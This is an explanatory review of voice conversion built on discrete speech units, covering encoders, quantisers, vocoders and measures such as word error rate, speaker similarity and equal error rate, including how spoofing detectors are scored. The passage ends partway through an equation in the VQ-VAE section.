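# Voice conversion with discrete speech units: separating words from voice, rebuilding speech with a vocoder, and the risk of impersonation

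## Voice conversion and the models that carry it out

Voice conversion changes a recording of speech so that the same words seem to come from another person. The source speaker is the person who spoke in the recording, and the target speaker is the person whose voice the output should have. According to King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, the work began in the 1980s to give text-to-speech systems a wider choice of voices. Current systems use neural networks, and one family of them turns the recording into a sequence of codes from a small inventory before generating new speech. The codes preserve most of the spoken content but little information about the speaker's identity.

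*Speech Resynthesis from Discrete Disentangled Self-Supervised Representations* (Polyak et al., 2021) describes a system of this kind. Suppose a speaker reads a three-second sentence and pauses for half a second before the last word. The system reduces the recording to 150 codes, one for every 20 milliseconds, and uses them to generate a new recording in a different person's voice. The new recording has the same words, and it keeps the same length and pause because each code produces 20 milliseconds of speech.

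The content of an utterance is its words and speech sounds, whoever says them. Prosody is the melody, rhythm and stress of its delivery. Timbre is the quality of sound that distinguishes one person's voice from another's at the same pitch and loudness. A converter should keep the content and replace the timbre, but it is unclear what it should do with prosody. Pitch and duration help a listener both make out the words and recognise who is talking. King therefore describes identity and content as entangled, and holds that only the intended use can determine what a converter should keep.

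### Sound, spectrograms and networks

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements taken by a microphone many times a second. The number per second is the sampling rate, and 16,000 (16 kHz) is common in speech research. One measurement isn't enough to tell an "a" from an "s", so software cuts the wave into short overlapping stretches called frames and calculates how much energy each frame has at each frequency. The energy values from all the frames, placed side by side, form a spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. A mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands, narrow for low frequencies and wide for high ones, roughly as human hearing does.

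van Niekerk, Carbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Discrete and Soft Speech Units for Improved Voice Conversion*, took a 64-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds and used 128 bands, so one second of speech became a grid of 100 columns and 128 rows. Such a grid lacks phase, the position of each component of the wave in its cycle. The vocoder, the network that generates the final sound wave, has to fill that in.

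In a vowel, the vocal folds vibrate at a rate called the fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch. The throat and mouth filter the resulting buzz, strengthening some frequencies over others. *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges* (Sisman, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2020) calls this the source-filter model, and most vocoders before the neural ones used some form of it. The filter changes from vowel to vowel. It also differs from person to person, which is a large part of why voices differ in timbre. Sounds such as "s" and "f" have no F0 because the vocal folds do not vibrate.

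An encoder is a network that turns its input into a more useful internal form, here a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder generates output from such vectors. An embedding is a vector that a network learns to assign to something, so that similar things receive similar vectors. A speaker embedding is an embedding of a voice. Polyak and colleagues used a speaker encoder that turns a recording into 256 numbers summarising how the person sounds.

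### Cloning, disguise and pitch shifting

Voice cloning usually starts from text. Someone types a sentence and supplies a sample of the target speaker's voice, and the system generates the delivery. Voice conversion starts from speech, so a performer's timing and melody can carry over.

Voice cloning and voice conversion share a great deal of their engineering. *TTSonic* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance model that does both. For cloning, a language model predicts the speech codes from the text. For conversion, the system skips the language model and takes the codes from the source speaker's recording. In both cases, the same decoder turns the codes into sound in the target voice. The practical difference is that most converters rely on the source speaker for the performance, so anyone who wants an angry-sounding recording has to speak angrily.

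In voice disguise, the speaker only wants to avoid being recognised, so any other voice will do, including one that belongs to no real person. Voice conversion can also serve this purpose, and most voice anonymisation methods use it with an invented target voice.

Pitch shifting is much simpler. One classic method, pitch-synchronous overlap-add, cuts the wave into overlapping pieces, one per vibration of the vocal folds, and adds them back together at a closer or wider spacing. Sisman and colleagues rate it as effective for changing F0 but awkward for unvoiced sounds, which are made without vocal fold vibration. It leaves the filtering by the throat and mouth largely unchanged, so the result sounds like the same person speaking higher or lower.

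### Paired recordings and the detour through text

Early converters analysed the source speech frame by frame, mapped each frame to what the target speaker would have produced, and rebuilt a wave from the result. The mapping was the hard part. To learn it, a system needed source frames paired with the matching target frames, and the simplest way to get these pairs was to record both people reading the same sentences. Researchers call such recordings parallel data.

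Two people read the same sentence at different speeds, so an alignment procedure (dynamic time warping) stretched one recording to fit the other and paired up their frames. Statistical models then learned the typical relation between the paired frames, but the output often sounded muffled because the models averaged over many examples. The delivery hardly changed, because a frame-by-frame mapping outputs as many frames as it receives, which preserves the source speaker's pace, and systems often only shifted and scaled the pitch to the target speaker's range.

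Every new pair of speakers needed new paired recordings, which speakers without a common language could not make. Some researchers looked for pairs in unrelated recordings. One algorithm matched each source frame with the most similar target frame, trained a converter on those matches, converted the source speech, and repeated the matching with the converted speech. *The Voice Conversion Challenge 2018* (2018), a paper on a public comparison of systems, lists this kind of artificial pairing among three typical approaches and adds that none had become dominant.

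Another approach is to recognise the words and speak them again. Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2020) built a simple version of this cascade in *The Sequence-to-Sequence Baseline for the Voice Conversion Challenge 2020*. A speech recogniser transcribes the source speaker, a text-to-speech model reads the transcript in the target voice, and a vocoder produces the waveform. They call the recogniser a "speaker normalizer" because a transcript contains no information about the speaker's voice. The method doesn't need different speakers to record the same sentences. The recogniser was trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech from over 2,000 people. The text-to-speech model was trained on speech from a similar group, then on 70 sentences (about five minutes) from the target speaker.

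In the challenge's same-language task, listeners attributed about 90% of the converted sentences to the target speaker, which put the cascade second among 31 systems. It came eleventh on naturalness, scoring about 3.5 out of 5. An automatic recogniser got 1% to 8% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 20% to 31% in the converted ones. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the synthesis step.

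The delivery suffered for a more basic reason, which is that a sincere "great" and a sarcastic one have the same transcript. Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2021) explain in a follow-up, *On Prosody Modeling for ASR+TTS based Voice Conversion*, that the text does not determine which of many deliveries a text-to-speech model should use, so the model produces an average of those in its training data.

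One way to try to keep the source speaker's delivery is to extract a style vector from the source recording and give it to the synthesiser. *Voice Conversion by Cascading Automatic Speech Recognition and Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2020) describes a system that did this and won the same-language task, but according to Huang and colleagues, the winners' own comparison found no significant gain from the vector. They attribute this to a mismatch, since the vector comes from the target speaker in training but from the source speaker in use. They preferred to predict the style from the text, which cut the word error rate of their text cascade from 24.0% to 13.1%. However, the prediction follows the target speaker's habits, so the source speaker's delivery is still lost.

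In the same experiments, neither repair helped much when the researchers replaced the transcript with finer, frame-by-frame features, which they took as a sign that such features already carried the prosody. van Niekerk and colleagues later compared the text cascade with a converter built on discrete codes. The cascade made slightly fewer word errors (7.4% against 8.1%), but listeners found it less natural (3.15 against 3.37 out of 5), and the researchers suspect prosody was the reason. The margins of error on the two ratings just touch, so this is only weak evidence of a difference in naturalness. Recognition-based conversion has not gone away, and King considers it the best approach wherever an accurate recogniser exists, though this includes systems that pass on the recogniser's internal features instead of text.

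### The chain in outline

A code-based converter keeps the two halves of the cascade and changes what passes between them. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The Academia Sinica Systems of Voice Conversion for VCC2020*, did exactly this in the cross-language task of the same challenge, where their synthesiser read symbols that a network had learned without any transcripts. The chain runs:

source recording → content encoder → quantiser → discrete speech units + target-voice information → vocoder → converted recording

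The content encoder is usually a self-supervised model, a network that learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden stretches of speech. It produces one vector for each short stretch, typically 20 milliseconds. The quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a finite list of K vectors. The index of that entry is a discrete speech unit. Polyak et al. and van Niekerk et al. both used K = 100 with their self-supervised encoders, so a second of speech becomes 50 numbers, each with 100 possible values.

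The target voice can be specified with a speaker embedding, which lets the system handle people who were not in its training data. A simple label is enough when the set of target speakers is fixed. van Niekerk and colleagues needed neither, because they trained the later stages on one woman's recordings and the system could speak only in her voice. They also added a network that turns the units into a mel spectrogram for the vocoder. Polyak and colleagues skipped the spectrogram and gave the vocoder the units, a speaker embedding and a second, much coarser sequence of codes for F0.

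This chain needs no parallel data because the generating half learns by resynthesis, rebuilding each recording from its own units and speaker embedding. Zhang and colleagues state that they never mixed speakers during this stage of training. The system combines one person's units with another person's embedding only at conversion. The method therefore depends on the units holding little of the speaker's voice. If they keep traces of the source speaker, the generating half can learn to rely on those traces, which will then reach the converted recording.

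### From 2017 to 2026

This line of work starts with *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, in which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) trained an encoder and a decoder together with a 512-entry codebook between them, a design they named VQ-VAE. Given one speaker's codes and another speaker's label, the decoder produced the same sentence in the second voice, although even reconstructing speech in the original voice altered the prosody. In the Zero Resource Speech Challenges, which *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) traces back to 2015, researchers looked for the sound units of a language without any text. Dunbar, Algayres and colleagues (2019) added synthesis in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2019*, where entrants had to find units in untranscribed speech and use them to repeat new speakers' sentences in a target voice. Of the nineteen systems entered,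 those whose codes were as sparse as a phonetic transcription tended to do poorly. Polyak and colleagues published their resynthesis work in 2021, followed by van Niekerk and colleagues with soft units, which record a probability for every code instead of choosing one. In *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sort the methods into acoustic tokens, which preserve as much of the signal as possible, and semantic tokens, which favour phonetic content. Semantic tokens lose acoustic detail, as *Phoenix TTS* (2026) points out. TTSonic, also from 2026, uses 16,384 possible codes, one every 40 milliseconds. In *StyleStream 2.0*, Liu, Lee and Anumanchipalli (2026) convert timbre, accent and emotion together with a delay of about half a second on a consumer graphics card. Their system uses a 45-entry quantiser only during training, and during conversion it passes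 on the continuous vectors from just before that step.

### Uses

Van Niekerk and colleagues give two examples of voice conversion in use: the young Luke Skywalker's voice in *The Mandalorian* and the restored voice of a man with amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal proteins build up. Sisman and colleagues add film dubbing and communication aids for people with impaired speech, and Huang and colleagues mention accent conversion for language learners. Conversion needs someone to speak the sentence, so a person who has lost speech altogether has to rely on cloning from text. King thinks the term "voice cloning" probably comes from work by Junichi Yamagishi and collaborators, who made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

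## Words, delivery and voice, and how each is measured

King holds that the intended use decides what a converter should keep. If so, comparing two converters requires a way to state what each one replaces. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a compact notation for this in *Vevo*, which presents a system that can copy the delivery and the timbre of a reference recording separately. They write an utterance as W(c, s, t), where W stands for speech, c for content, s for style and t for timbre.

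Linguists call the speech sounds in c phonemes, and changing one phoneme turns "fin" into "thin". Style is the manner of speaking, including accent, emotion and speaking habits. Prosody, the part of style that software can measure most directly, is how F0, energy and duration vary over the utterance. Timbre shows in features such as the spectral envelope, the smooth outline of energy across frequencies.

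The source recording is W(c₁, s₁, t₁), and the reference recording of the target speaker is W(c₂, s₂, t₂). Voice conversion replaces either the timbre alone, giving W(c₁, s₁, t₂), or both timbre and style, giving W(c₁, s₂, t₂). Cloning from text also aims at W(c₁, s₂, t₂), but starts with only the words c₁. Replacing only the style gives W(c₁, s₂, t₁), the same person speaking with a different accent or emotion. The output never includes the target's words, c₂, so the reference recording can be about anything.

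The notation has no symbol for who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues treat speaker identity as an impression that listeners form from timbre, habitual speech patterns and personal quirks. Identity therefore lies partly in t and partly in s, which makes the definitions hard to apply to real speech.

### Four hard cases

Vevo classes accent as style. A speaker from Leeds may say "bath" with the vowel of "cat", and a speaker from London with the vowel of "father". The word is the same but one phoneme differs, so the accent lies in s if c means the words, and some of it lies in c if c means the phonemes. A converter that keeps the speech sounds of a Leeds source will produce Leeds vowels in the Londoner's voice. van Niekerk and colleagues suspected something like this when their English-trained converter matched the target voice less well on French and Afrikaans speech.

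Speaking rate is easier to place. It belongs to s, since changing it alters neither the words nor the timbre. However, it is only loosely tied to the person. In *Flexible voices*, a review of research on how people recognise voices, Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018) point out that a speaker's rate differs between reading aloud and conversation, and that it drops with age. A system that copies s₂ from a few seconds of reference speech may copy a rate the target speaker used only because they were in a hurry.

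A laugh has no words, so c is empty during it, and a converter that works from a transcript will probably drop it. When and how long someone laughs is a habit, which belongs to s, while the resonances of the laugh belong to t. Replacing only t therefore produces the source speaker's pattern of laughter in the target speaker's timbre. A person's timbre also varies. Lavan and colleagues report that listeners sometimes did no better than chance when matching a spontaneous laugh to a series of vowels from the same person, so it is safer to treat t as a property of a recording than of a person.

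An impressionist who copies a politician's delivery but not the timbre produces W(c₁, s₂, t₁), the reverse of timbre-only conversion. By the definitions, this is not voice conversion, yet the audience recognises the politician at once. Professional impressionists probably change more than delivery. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* found them hard to tell from their targets, and compared pitch, intonation and hoarseness partly because impersonators had altered such features in earlier studies. Either way, delivery (s) can carry much of what makes someone recognisable, and a timbre-only converter leaves it unchanged.

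### Measuring the words

To measure how much of c has survived, researchers run a speech recogniser on the converted recording and align its transcript with the correct text. The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted, and N the number of words in the correct text. The phoneme error rate (PER) is the same sum over phonemes. Suppose the recogniser transcribes "He cut the fin" as "He cut the thin". One word in four is wrong, so WER is 25%, and one phoneme in ten is wrong, so PER is 10%.

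WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. *Kanade* (Huang, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for turning speech into discrete codes, reports a WER of 120.3% for one baseline system. That system had more or less regenerated the target speaker's reference recording, including its words.

The recogniser makes mistakes on genuine speech too, so an error rate means little without the rate for the original recordings. In the tests by Polyak and colleagues, it got 17.2% of the phonemes wrong in genuine recordings from VCTK, an English corpus with many speakers, so a converter's 20.9% was only 3.7 percentage points worse. In the Kanade tests, Huang and colleagues measured errors relative to the source recording, so genuine speech scores 0.0% and their rates can't be compared directly with those of Polyak and colleagues. Synthetic speech can even have a lower error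 rate than genuine speech. On accented English, Zhang and colleagues measured 10.9% for the genuine recordings and 6.4% for a synthesiser called MaskGCT, so a low rate partly reflects how well the speech suits the recogniser.

### Measuring the delivery

The usual measure of a preserved melody is the correlation between the source's F0 and the output's F0. If xⱼ and yⱼ are the two values in frame j, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

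r = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² · Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)² )

If the source's pitch is 100, 120 and 110 Hz over three frames, an output at 200, 240 and 220 Hz has the same melody in a higher voice, and the correlation r is 1. An output at 200, 220 and 240 Hz ends on a rise that the source did not have, and r falls to 0.5. Subtracting the averages removes the difference in register, as it should when the target speaker's voice is naturally higher. Huang and colleagues correlate the logarithm of F0, which fits hearing better because listeners judge pitch by ratios.

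F0 frame error is stricter about register. Polyak and colleagues define it as the percentage of frames in which the pitch is off by more than 20%, or in which only one of the original and the output has vocal fold vibration. Counting only the vibration errors gives the voicing decision error. F0 frame error suits resynthesis in the speaker's own voice, but in a conversion from a 110 Hz voice to a 210 Hz voice it would count every voiced frame as wrong, even if the melody matched. It also allows fairly large pitch errors, since 20% is about three semitones, enough to make a statement sound almost like a question.

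Neither measure captures rhythm, which hardly matters when a converter keeps the source's timing frame by frame but matters a lot when it replaces that timing. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rhythm measure called U3D. It sorts stretches of speech into phoneme-like groups, collects the durations in each group, and calculates how far the durations in one set of recordings would have to shift to match those in another. Two halves of one speaker's recordings were 2.15 apart on average, while two speakers with nearly the same syllable rate were 18.40 apart. Most of the second figure comes from the silence group (71.9), so the average largely reflects pauses.

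To measure emotion, many researchers compare embeddings from a network trained to classify emotions. Zhang and colleagues did so for Vevo and also used listener ratings. *The False Resonance* (2026) gives good reason to prefer the ratings. In controlled tests, differences in wording and speaker masked the emotional content of these embeddings, and the resulting scores did not match human perception.

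### Measuring the voice

Speaker verification is the automatic checking of whether two recordings come from the same person. A verification network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, and a program compares the two embeddings a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A careful test compares the output with both the target speaker and the source speaker, as in the tests for *Zero-VC* (2026), a converter for live speech. High similarity to the source suggests timbre leakage, meaning that traces of the source speaker's voice remain after conversion.

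Speaker similarity scores also need a baseline. In the Vevo tests, genuine speech scored 0.762 against the reference recording of the same speaker and 0.087 against the source speaker, so the usable scale ran from roughly 0.09 to 0.76. One version of the system, which passed on continuous features instead of codes, scored 0.250 for the target and 0.505 for the source, so its output was closer to the source speaker's voice than to the target's. Synthetic speech can also score higher than genuine speech. On audiobook speech, MaskGCT scored 0.781 and genuine recordings scored 0.763. The most likely explanation is that MaskGCT imitated the particular reference clip, including the microphone and the speaker's mood, rather than only the speaker's voice.

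Scores from different verifiers are not comparable because, as Carbonneau and colleagues note, the range of values varies from one verifier to the next. In *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025), which compared three synthesis systems, the order of the three fluctuated under two of the verifiers. In the Kanade results, the same tokeniser, used for text-to-speech, has a speaker similarity of 0.95 in one test suite and 0.48 in another.

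### The equal error rate, worked through

A similarity score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. Suppose a verifier compares twenty recordings with a stored sample of the target speaker. Ten are genuine recordings of that speaker and ten are conversions. The scores, from highest to lowest, are:

- genuine: 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55
- converted: 0.78, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60, 0.57, 0.52, 0.48, 0.41, 0.35, 0.30

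The verifier accepts everything at or above the threshold. It can go wrong by rejecting a genuine recording or by accepting a converted one.

| Threshold | Genuine recordings rejected | Converted recordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.68 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Raising the threshold reduces one error rate and increases the other. At 0.68 both rates are 20%, which is the equal error rate (EER). The EER would be 0% if every genuine recording had scored above every converted one, and about 50%, no better than chance, if the two sets of scores were thoroughly mixed. With ten recordings of each kind, the rates can only change in steps of ten percentage points, so real tests use many more comparisons. van Niekerk and colleagues paired each converted recording with 50 genuine recordings of the target speaker and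 added an equal number of pairs in which both recordings were genuine.

### Three ways to read the same number

Whether 20% is good depends on what the system had to tell apart, and papers on voice conversion differ on this.

| Test | What the system has to tell apart | EER near 0% | EER near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak and colleagues | The right target speaker from other enrolled speakers, given a converted recording | Good conversion | Failed conversion |
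| van Niekerk and colleagues; Huang and colleagues (Kanade) | Converted recordings from genuine recordings of the target speaker | Poor copy | Perfect copy |
| Detector of spoofed speech | Spoofed speech from genuine speech | Good for the defender | Useless detector |

Polyak and colleagues enrolled a set of speakers with the verifier and checked whether it matched each converted recording to the right one. A low equal error rate (EER) in this test means that the output is closer to its target speaker than to the others. van Niekerk and colleagues ran a harder test, checking whether the verifier could tell converted speech from real recordings of the target speaker. An EER near 50% is the best result there, because it means the verifier did no better than chance. Both groups converted speech into the voice of the same woman, from the LJSpeech corpus, using units from the same self-supervised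 model, HuBERT. Polyak and colleagues report an EER of 0.31% and van Niekerk and colleagues 49.8%, and both are excellent results for their tests.

The first test is easier to pass, because a copy can be recognisably of the right person and still be easy to tell from genuine speech. A system that merely played back recordings of the target speaker would do very well on the second test, even if the words were wrong, so an EER of this kind is useful only alongside a word error rate (WER). In the Kanade comparison, the system with the highest EER, 38.5%, had a WER of 120.3%, while the better of the two Kanade versions had an EER of 32.0%.

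Spoofed speech is synthetic, converted or replayed speech that someone presents as a real person's live speech. A spoofing detector scores each recording for how genuine it seems. If the twenty scores above came from a detector, an EER of 20% would mean that it accepts two spoofed recordings in ten and rejects two genuine callers in ten. A bank that wanted to stop more spoofed recordings could set the threshold at 0.75, which would stop nine in ten but also reject four genuine callers in ten. The EER therefore doesn't determine which threshold to use. The same set of conversions can give a verifier an EER of 50% and a detector an EER of 0%, because the verifier compares voices, while the detector can use any trace left by the synthesis.

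The Kanade paper reports another use of speaker verification, in which verifiers were trained on the codes themselves. Their equal error rate (EER) of 44.1% was a good result because it meant the codes contained little information about the speaker.

### How far a verifier agrees with an ear

Verification networks can learn to tell people apart without representing everything that makes a voice familiar. Carbonneau and colleagues tried to predict measurable features of speech from the embeddings of seven verifiers. They could predict average pitch and voice quality, but mostly not speaking rate, the length of voiced stretches, or the variation in pitch and loudness. In the notation above, the cosine score reflects t and the pitch range but leaves out most of s, so it should be too low for an impressionist and too high for a converter that gets the timbre right and the rhythm wrong.

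The same researchers showed that speaker verifiers can fail to match recordings of the same person. They split each speaker's recordings into two groups and measured the EER between them, which should be 50%. It was 50% when the groups were random, but fell to between 30% and 39%, depending on the verifier, when one group held the short recordings and the other the long ones. White noise with a hundredth of the power of the speech lowered it to between 15% and 38%, and a simple tone filter lowered it to 1% for one verifier. Matching the tonal balance of the recordings undid most of the filter's effect. A converter with noisy or dull output may therefore score poorly on speaker similarity when its real fault is sound quality.

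Better verifiers may not agree better with human listeners. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained networks under 35 conditions, combining five network set-ups with seven training objectives. They compared how each network ranked 16,905 pairs of recordings from different speakers with how listeners had rated the pairs for similarity, from 1 to 6. The rank correlation between a network's EER and its agreement with listeners was +0.07, which is practically no relation. It would have been strongly negative if networks with lower EERs had agreed better with listeners.

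The training objective did matter. Agreement with listeners ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, and it was lower for networks that spread their speakers out along more directions. Chen and colleagues measure this spread with an effective dimensionality, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. A network that uses a hundred directions equally scores 100. The rank correlation between effective dimensionality and agreement with listeners was −0.95. When they limited the worst-aligned network to three numbers per voice instead of 192, its agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but its EER became many times worse. Listeners seem to judge similarity along a few broad dimensions, whereas verifiers gain accuracy from many fine ones.

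Cosine scores still have some value. The recordings came from real people, not converters, and most pairs had only about two ratings, so the listeners' ordering was noisy. Chen and colleagues also deliberately excluded pairs from the same speaker, because knowing only whether two clips share a speaker gives a rank correlation of 0.715 with the ratings. A verifier's score is probably a fair measure of whether a conversion is close to the target speaker, but a poor way to decide which of two good conversions is closer. Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, found a compatible result with 43 general speech and audio models, whose embeddings matched human ratings partially and to very different degrees.

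### Asking listeners, and which listeners

Researchers can also use a mean opinion score (MOS) test, in which listeners rate each recording from 1 to 5 and the ratings are averaged. The question varies between tests. For Vevo, listeners rated naturalness against their expectations for AI voices, with 3 meaning that the speech met them and 4 that it exceeded them, so the same recording would presumably score lower as expectations rise. To rate similarity, they compared a recording with a reference and gave 5 if it sounded like exactly the same person and 4 if it sounded only like a similar person.

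In a MUSHRA test (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), listeners hear several versions of a sentence together and rate them on a scale that runs to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately bad one, which show whether a listener is paying attention and give the scale two fixed points. Genuine speech doesn't reach the top of either the MUSHRA or the MOS scale. Listeners in a MUSHRA test for Kanade gave genuine recordings 78.0 and rated three machine reconstructions higher. In the resynthesis tests by Polyak and colleagues, genuine VCTK recordings got a MOS of 4.08 and the HuBERT-based resynthesis got 3.41, each with a margin of 0.66, so the intervals overlap. Some papers also report a predicted MOS from a network trained to predict listeners' ratings, but the network may judge speech differently from a human listener.

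Listeners in such tests are nearly always strangers to the target speaker, and people process unfamiliar voices differently from familiar ones. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* describes patients with brain lesions who had lost either the ability to tell unfamiliar voices apart or the ability to recognise familiar ones, but not both. In one experiment that Lavan and colleagues review, people sorted 30 short clips of two speakers from a television programme by who was speaking. People who had never seen the programme identified between four and nine speakers, and people who knew it identified three or four. The main mistake of those who didn't know the voices was to attribute different clips of the same speaker to several people.

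A listener who doesn't know the speaker can rate similarity too low or too high. They may mark down a good conversion because it is excited and the reference clip is calm. With only that clip to go by, they will also miss a wrong laugh or rhythm that the speaker's daughter would notice at once. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person in a median of 83.3% of trials, compared with 11.1% for two different people with similar voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, which also tested unfamiliar voices, cautions that the same clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well.

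Knowing the speaker may not always help, though. CREST's *synthetic celebs fabricated family protecting against a new breed of cybercrime*, an article on listening tests with celebrities' voices, suggests that personal experience of a speaker can cloud judgement, while a stranger can assess the voice impartially. However, listeners know celebrities from television rather than personally, and the researchers planned to test family and friends next.

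## How discrete speech units are made and why they drop the speaker

A code-based converter loses most of the source speaker's voice in the content encoder or the quantiser, before the vocoder runs. It isn't obvious which of the two removes more, or why either should discard the voice rather than the words. Much depends on how researchers train them.

### Encoders that learn by prediction

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) trains an encoder to recognise what comes next in a recording. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) built an encoder that converts a 16 kHz waveform into one vector, z, every 10 milliseconds. A second network processes these vectors in order and keeps a running summary of the speech so far, called the context vector c. The system has to use c to predict the next 12 vectors, which cover 120 milliseconds.

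Predicting the sound wave itself would waste most of the network's effort on noise and fine detail. The system therefore only has to pick the true future vector out of a line-up that also contains decoys from elsewhere in the training data. It gives each candidate a score

f = exp(zᵀ W c)

where W is a learned matrix, with a different one for each number of steps ahead. The loss is

L = −log( f(true) / Σ f(all candidates) )

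Suppose there are four candidates, and the true one scores 8 while the decoys score 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The true one has 80% of the total score, so the system assigns it a probability of 0.8, and the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If all four had scored the same, the loss would be ln 4, or 1.39.

CPC's context vectors carry much more information about phonemes when it is trained to predict further ahead. A simple classifier using these vectors identified the phoneme in each frame 28.5% of the time when CPC had trained on two steps ahead, hardly better than with an untrained network (27.6%). With 12 steps, accuracy rose to 64.6%, compared with 74.6% for a network of the same design that learned directly from phoneme labels. The sound barely changes over two steps, so the system can predict well by assuming it stays the same. Predicting a tenth of a second ahead requires some information about which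 speech sound is in progress.

The same context vectors also identified the right speaker out of 251 in 97.4% of cases. The training objective should lead to this. With N candidates and loss L, log N − L is a lower bound on the information that the context shares with the future, so training increases that shared information, which includes the speaker's voice because it stays the same over a tenth of a second. If some decoys come from other people, recognising the voice is also an easy way to eliminate them, so training does not push the encoder to drop the speaker.

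HuBERT, the encoder behind many speech units, has a different exercise to solve. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, trained it in four steps:

1. For each frame of 960 hours of audiobooks, compute 39 numbers that describe the broad shape of the spectrum and how it is changing (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs). Sort the frames into 100 clusters and use the cluster number as the frame's label.
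2. Feed the raw waveform to the network, which turns it into one vector per 20 milliseconds, and blank out random stretches of ten vectors.
3. Train the network to predict the labels of the blanked frames from the speech around them.
4. Cluster the trained network's own internal vectors into 500 groups, and train again with the new labels.

If M is the set of blanked frames, zₜ the label of frame t, and X̃ the recording with the gaps, the loss is

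L = −Σ log p(zₜ | X̃), summed over t in M

Hsu and colleagues left the visible frames out of the loss because a network can label those by imitating the clustering, whereas to fill a gap of 200 milliseconds it has to learn how speech sounds follow one another. They found that the labels could be crude as long as they were consistent. The largest HuBERT models went through a further round of training, on 60,000 hours of speech, with labels from a smaller HuBERT. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) compares HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model whose loss resembles CPC's, and argues for the claim in its title.

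Encoding the speaker's voice helps HuBERT less in training than it helps CPC, because HuBERT has no decoys to rule out and its first labels come from MFCCs, which leave out pitch. It presumably still helps somewhat, because the same vowel from two people can fall into different clusters. HuBERT's continuous vectors do keep much of the voice, since they leaked the source speaker in the Vevo tests.

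### Clustering the vectors

A HuBERT vector has 768 numbers in the base model and 1,024 in the large one. Most researchers turn these vectors into units with k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with K points, called centroids. It assigns every vector in a training set to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the centroids barely move. The final centroids are the codebook. Researchers run this clustering after HuBERT is trained, and it is separate from the clustering that made the training labels.

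An example with two numbers per vector and K = 4 shows how the assignment works. Three people say the same vowel, and the encoder produces (2.8, 1.0) for speaker A, (3.4, 1.2) for speaker B and (2.9, 1.7) for speaker C. The squared distance from A's vector to the codebook entry (4, 0) is (2.8 − 4)² + (1.0 − 0)² = 1.44 + 1.00 = 2.44. The other distances follow in the same way:

| Unit | Codebook entry | Distance² from A | Distance² from B | Distance² from C |
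|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 8.84 | 13.00 | 11.30 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 2.44 | 1.80 | 4.10 |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 7.24 | 9.00 | 5.30 |
| 4 | (3, 3) | 4.04 | 3.40 | 1.70 |

Speakers A and B both get unit 2, so the decoder receives the same input for both and the difference between their voices is lost. Speaker C's vector lies across a boundary and becomes unit 4, so the unit still carries some information about C's voice. If the clustering continued, the centroid of unit 2 would move to the average of A's and B's vectors, (3.1, 1.1).

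Researchers now usually cluster large amounts of speech. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) describes running k-means on 2,000 hours of speech, at 50 vectors a second, with 125 to 5,000 clusters. For HuBERT, the choice of recordings used to form the clusters may matter little. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) compared two 100-entry codebooks, one made from neutral reading and the other from emotional speech. On the same test recordings, the entries of both codebooks appeared with nearly identical frequencies, which suggests that the clusters follow speech sounds more than mood. *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2025) likewise found that k-means clusters separate vowels, consonants and semi-vowels (sounds such as "w") quite well.

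### Learning the codebook together with the decoder

The VQ-VAE, which came before HuBERT, learns its encoder, codebook and decoder together. For an input x, the quantiser applies the same rule as above to the encoder's vector z_e and the codebook entries e₁ to e_K:

z_q = e_k, where k is the j that minimises ‖z_e − e_j‖

The decoder then has to rebuild x from z_q. In their 2017 paper, van den Oord and colleagues trained the system with a loss of three terms. With the sign of the first written so that lower is better, it is

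L = −log p(x | z_q) + ‖sg[z_e] − e‖² + β‖z_e − sg[e]‖²

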